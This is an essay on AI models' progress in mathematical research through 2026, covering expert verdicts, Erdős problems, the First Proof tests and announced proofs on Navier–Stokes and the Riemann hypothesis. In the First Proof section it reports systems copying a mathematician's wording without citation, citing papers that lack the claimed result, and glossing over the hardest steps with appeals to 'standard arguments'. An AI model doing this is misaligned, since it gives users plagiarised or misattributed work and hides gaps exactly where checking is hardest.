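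The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research* suggested that Tao's "mediocre" verdict might now be outdated. Gowers was more cautious about generalizing from his experience. Combinatorics starts from definite questions, whereas mathematicians in other areas often explore a group of related ideas and must recognize which observations are interesting. In his other recent collaborations, models had made useful contributions but supplied no game-changing ideas.

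### Lean tasks in hours

A few weeks later, Tao reported a large change in formalization too. In March, he and Klowden had estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it normally. On 21 June 2026, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), he wrote that AI was completing almost every formalization task he posted for a number theory project within hours. Shortly before, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. In his third trial, o1 had made several mistakes just in stating the lemmas. Lean checks these proofs automatically, so judging this success relies less on an expert's impression than judging the others does.

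### Different yardsticks

The comparisons with students can't be placed on a single scale because the mathematicians were judging different kinds of work. One mathematician praised a model's performance on hard questions with known answers, while Tao had in mind someone who carries out steps in a project. Gowers judged whether a finished piece of work could go into a thesis. A student who writes a thesis chapter has usually also learned how to approach the next problem, which the models Tao described in March could not do.

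It is safer to compare each person's verdict with their own earlier experience. Aaronson saw a large improvement over one year and Gowers over six months. Tao went from prodding o1 toward a known solution to using a proof he had been unable to find. None of them repeated the same task under the same conditions, but each at least applied similar standards both times.

Some of these mathematicians had ties to the companies or their contractors. Ono was a paid consultant to Epoch AI, Gowers had co-written a paper with OpenAI staff, and Tao had appeared at an OpenAI event. These ties could have made them more generous, although Gowers was cautious in the paper with OpenAI staff and enthusiastic on his own blog.

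The choice of tasks is probably a bigger problem. Gowers looked for questions that might be easy, and Aaronson's lemma turned out to have a standard solution. People are also more likely to report that a model solved their problem than that they found an error in its proof.

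## What systematic tests and solved problems show

Recording both successes and failures on a fixed list of problems gives a fairer picture than individual accounts. Mathematicians have tried this with old open problems and with new ones written as a test. AI also solved several famous problems during 2026, which is a different kind of evidence.

### Fifty Erdős problems

A public website lists about 1,100 problems by Paul Erdős. Some are among the hardest in mathematics, and others are passing remarks that nobody pursued. On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for a tightened version of problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle, another AI tool, translated the proof into Lean and fixed some minor errors. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao said that AI had solved the problem "more or less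 autonomously" after some initial feedback, and without copying a published solution.

Tao also warned against reading too much into such successes. A problem that has stayed open for 50 years may never have had a serious attempt, and several that AI "solved" already had published solutions. He estimated that only 1 to 2 percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help.

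In March he told Patel that AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems and about six hundred remained open. Almost all of the fifty had practically no literature, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Solutions by AI alone had appeared for about a month and then stopped, although Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list.

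Tao said that in systematic studies, an AI tool's success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1 or 2 percent. At that rate, 1,000 attempts on old problems would yield 10 to 20 solutions. If people publicize only the solutions, readers don't hear about the 980 or more failures.

An average success rate of 2 percent could arise in two ways. If a tool had a 2 percent chance on every problem, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts at the same problem would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, so repeated attempts would help. But if it could reliably solve 2 percent of the problems and none of the others, further attempts would be useless. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since the later sweeps found so little.

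A low success rate on open problems doesn't show that a model is worse than a competent student. Nobody has given 1,000 Erdős problems to graduate students, who would presumably solve almost none of them. A model may also do far better on problems chosen because they look manageable, like the ones Gowers picked.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test closer to a student's work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents ten questions from their own research, most of them drawn from lemmas in larger projects. The mathematicians had solved each question in about five pages or less, but kept the solutions encrypted until 13 February.

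One question is about graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges. If every vertex is given a number, the squared differences along the edges add up to a total. A set of vertices is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers, the edges inside the set contribute at most a fraction ε of that total. The question is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph with n vertices has an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices. The question can be stated in a paragraph, but no standard calculation obviously settles it.

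In preliminary tests with one attempt per question, the best public models struggled with many of the ten. OpenAI then ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten and posted the results on 14 February. According to The Sociable, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, counted at least six solutions as likely correct. After reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI conceded that one of these, its solution to problem 2, was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five attempts with a high chance of being correct. This was still a good result, given that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

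OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it for fuller explanations after experts had commented, as a supervisor might with a student. But for some problems they also picked the best of a few attempts, which hides how often the model failed. OpenAI admitted that the process was less clean than a proper evaluation requires.

A second round in June was much better controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves on ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams had built the other three on public models. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system each came from. For seven problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.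 For two others, the best attempt was potentially viable but needed substantial repair.

Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems basically right. Nature concluded that the models were less skilled than top mathematicians, but that is a far higher standard than Tao's competent graduate student.

Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who set one of the problems, had recently solved an old question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. His problem was a variant that replaced the paper with flat triangles that could stretch in some directions. Before the test, he wrote that "a good graduate student" who knew his earlier solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that one who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all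 by adapting his proof after recognizing for themselves that it was relevant. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that models had reached Tao's threshold on at least one kind of task, because an expert set the standard in advance.

However, several of the solutions copied Schwartz's wording, in places line by line, without citing his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues said they would have flagged this as plagiarism in a human submission.

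The time people had spent on a problem did not predict well how the systems would do on it. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks for a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, and one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees. But none of the systems made substantial progress on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, on which Larry Guth of MIT had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks.

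Referees also found that the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones. The systems sometimes appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. This is a serious weakness in an assistant, because the user has to find the gap in the part of the proof that is hardest to check.

### Famous problems, May to November 2026

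In his October 2024 interview with Wong, Tao doubted that giving AI the hardest problems in mathematics would be very successful. That doubt still looked reasonable in February 2026, when he compared AI tools to a junior co-author, but it became untenable within months.

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that for every c > 0, the maximum is below n^(1+c) once n is large enough. The model showed that this fails for some c. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Litt called it the first result "produced autonomously by an AI" that he found exciting in itself.

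By July, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture stated that a map whose coordinates are polynomials has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. The counterexample is a single explicit map, and Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. The formula doesn't show how much the user guided the model.

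The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe the velocity u and pressure p of an incompressible fluid of constant density:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here ν is the viscosity, which smooths out the motion, and f is an external force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can, using a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force, with its total energy staying finite. This establishes statement C of the official problem, for fluid filling all of space, and statement D, its counterpart for periodic flows.

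The force is essential to this result. Most specialists had been thinking of the case f = 0, where the fluid must break down through its own motion, and the proof does not settle that case. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not." Three other mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without a contrived force.

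People mostly directed the work. OpenAI staff chose the problem after hearing a rumor that others had solved two of the prize problems, and they assigned separate groups of AI agents to try to prove or disprove it. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff later used a coding tool, Codex, to combine the most useful insights from different groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text), and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Directing so many agents is more like running a very large institute than advising one student. The general approach also built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years developing ways to design a force that causes such a breakdown.

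The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n when the real part of s exceeds 1, and it extends to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of the extended function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at negative even integers. Equivalently, the function ψ(x) from Tao's third trial differs from x by at most a constant times √x·(log x)² for large x, a much tighter bound than the prime number theorem gives.

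On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a specialist contributed more to the mathematics here than in OpenAI's proof. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof checkers by the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same article reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University,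 also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on 20 November.

### Solving a problem and doing a student's work

Tao had partly anticipated such successes in March, when he told Patel that an AI might get lucky and solve a prestigious problem through a back door everyone else had missed. He said people would then try the same tools on their favorite problems and find that the tools worked 1 or 2 percent of the time. The result on the forced version of Navier–Stokes fits the first part of this prediction fairly well.

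Tao went further in a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October, arguing that mathematics had moved from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance. He said that with enough computing power, the best models could solve many open problems that people had thought difficult. Increasingly often, the person prompting the model needed "no special expertise" (Tao, 2026, *Math 2.0*). This contrasts with his doubt in 2024 and the hints he had to give o1. But he also said that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved even after massive computation, and that AI's abilities were "extremely jagged", both within mathematics and outside it.

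It would be odd to deny that a system proves theorems at graduate student level when it can prove what no graduate student has. But a mathematician who hands out a dozen small tasks a month can't infer from a few spectacular proofs how many will come back right. We don't even have a failure rate for famous problems, because OpenAI started on all the open prize problems and then moved agents from the others to Navier–Stokes. The second round of First Proof is better evidence about assigned work, though it tested models that were public in May, before most of these breakthroughs.

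Neither round tested whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or invent a useful definition. Abouzaid and colleagues regard this work as at least as important as proving theorems, but had no concrete proposal for measuring it. Unlike a research assistant in Tao's sense, a student who is supposed to become independent needs these skills.

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, objected to measuring progress by solved problems. Tao (2026) reproduced their declaration in full in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem reliably produced new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. Rushed announcements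 leave little time for this or for crediting earlier work. The medalists added that they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills, which a model's solution does not do.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later illustrated their concern. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but so far they can learn little from the proof. This objection is weaker for everyday lemmas. Someone who needs one inequality to finish a paper benefits from a correct proof even if it is ugly, as long as checking it doesn't take too long.

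Tao also worried that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that a mere rumor could now trigger a huge AI effort to solve one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

At the end of October, in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) shared a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. The academy expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and judging whether AI's results are reliable. The claim about key ideas already looks doubtful, given the new approach to the heat equation problem and Claude's suggestion to Alpöge. The claim about questions is harder to assess, because no test has yet measured how well AI chooses them.
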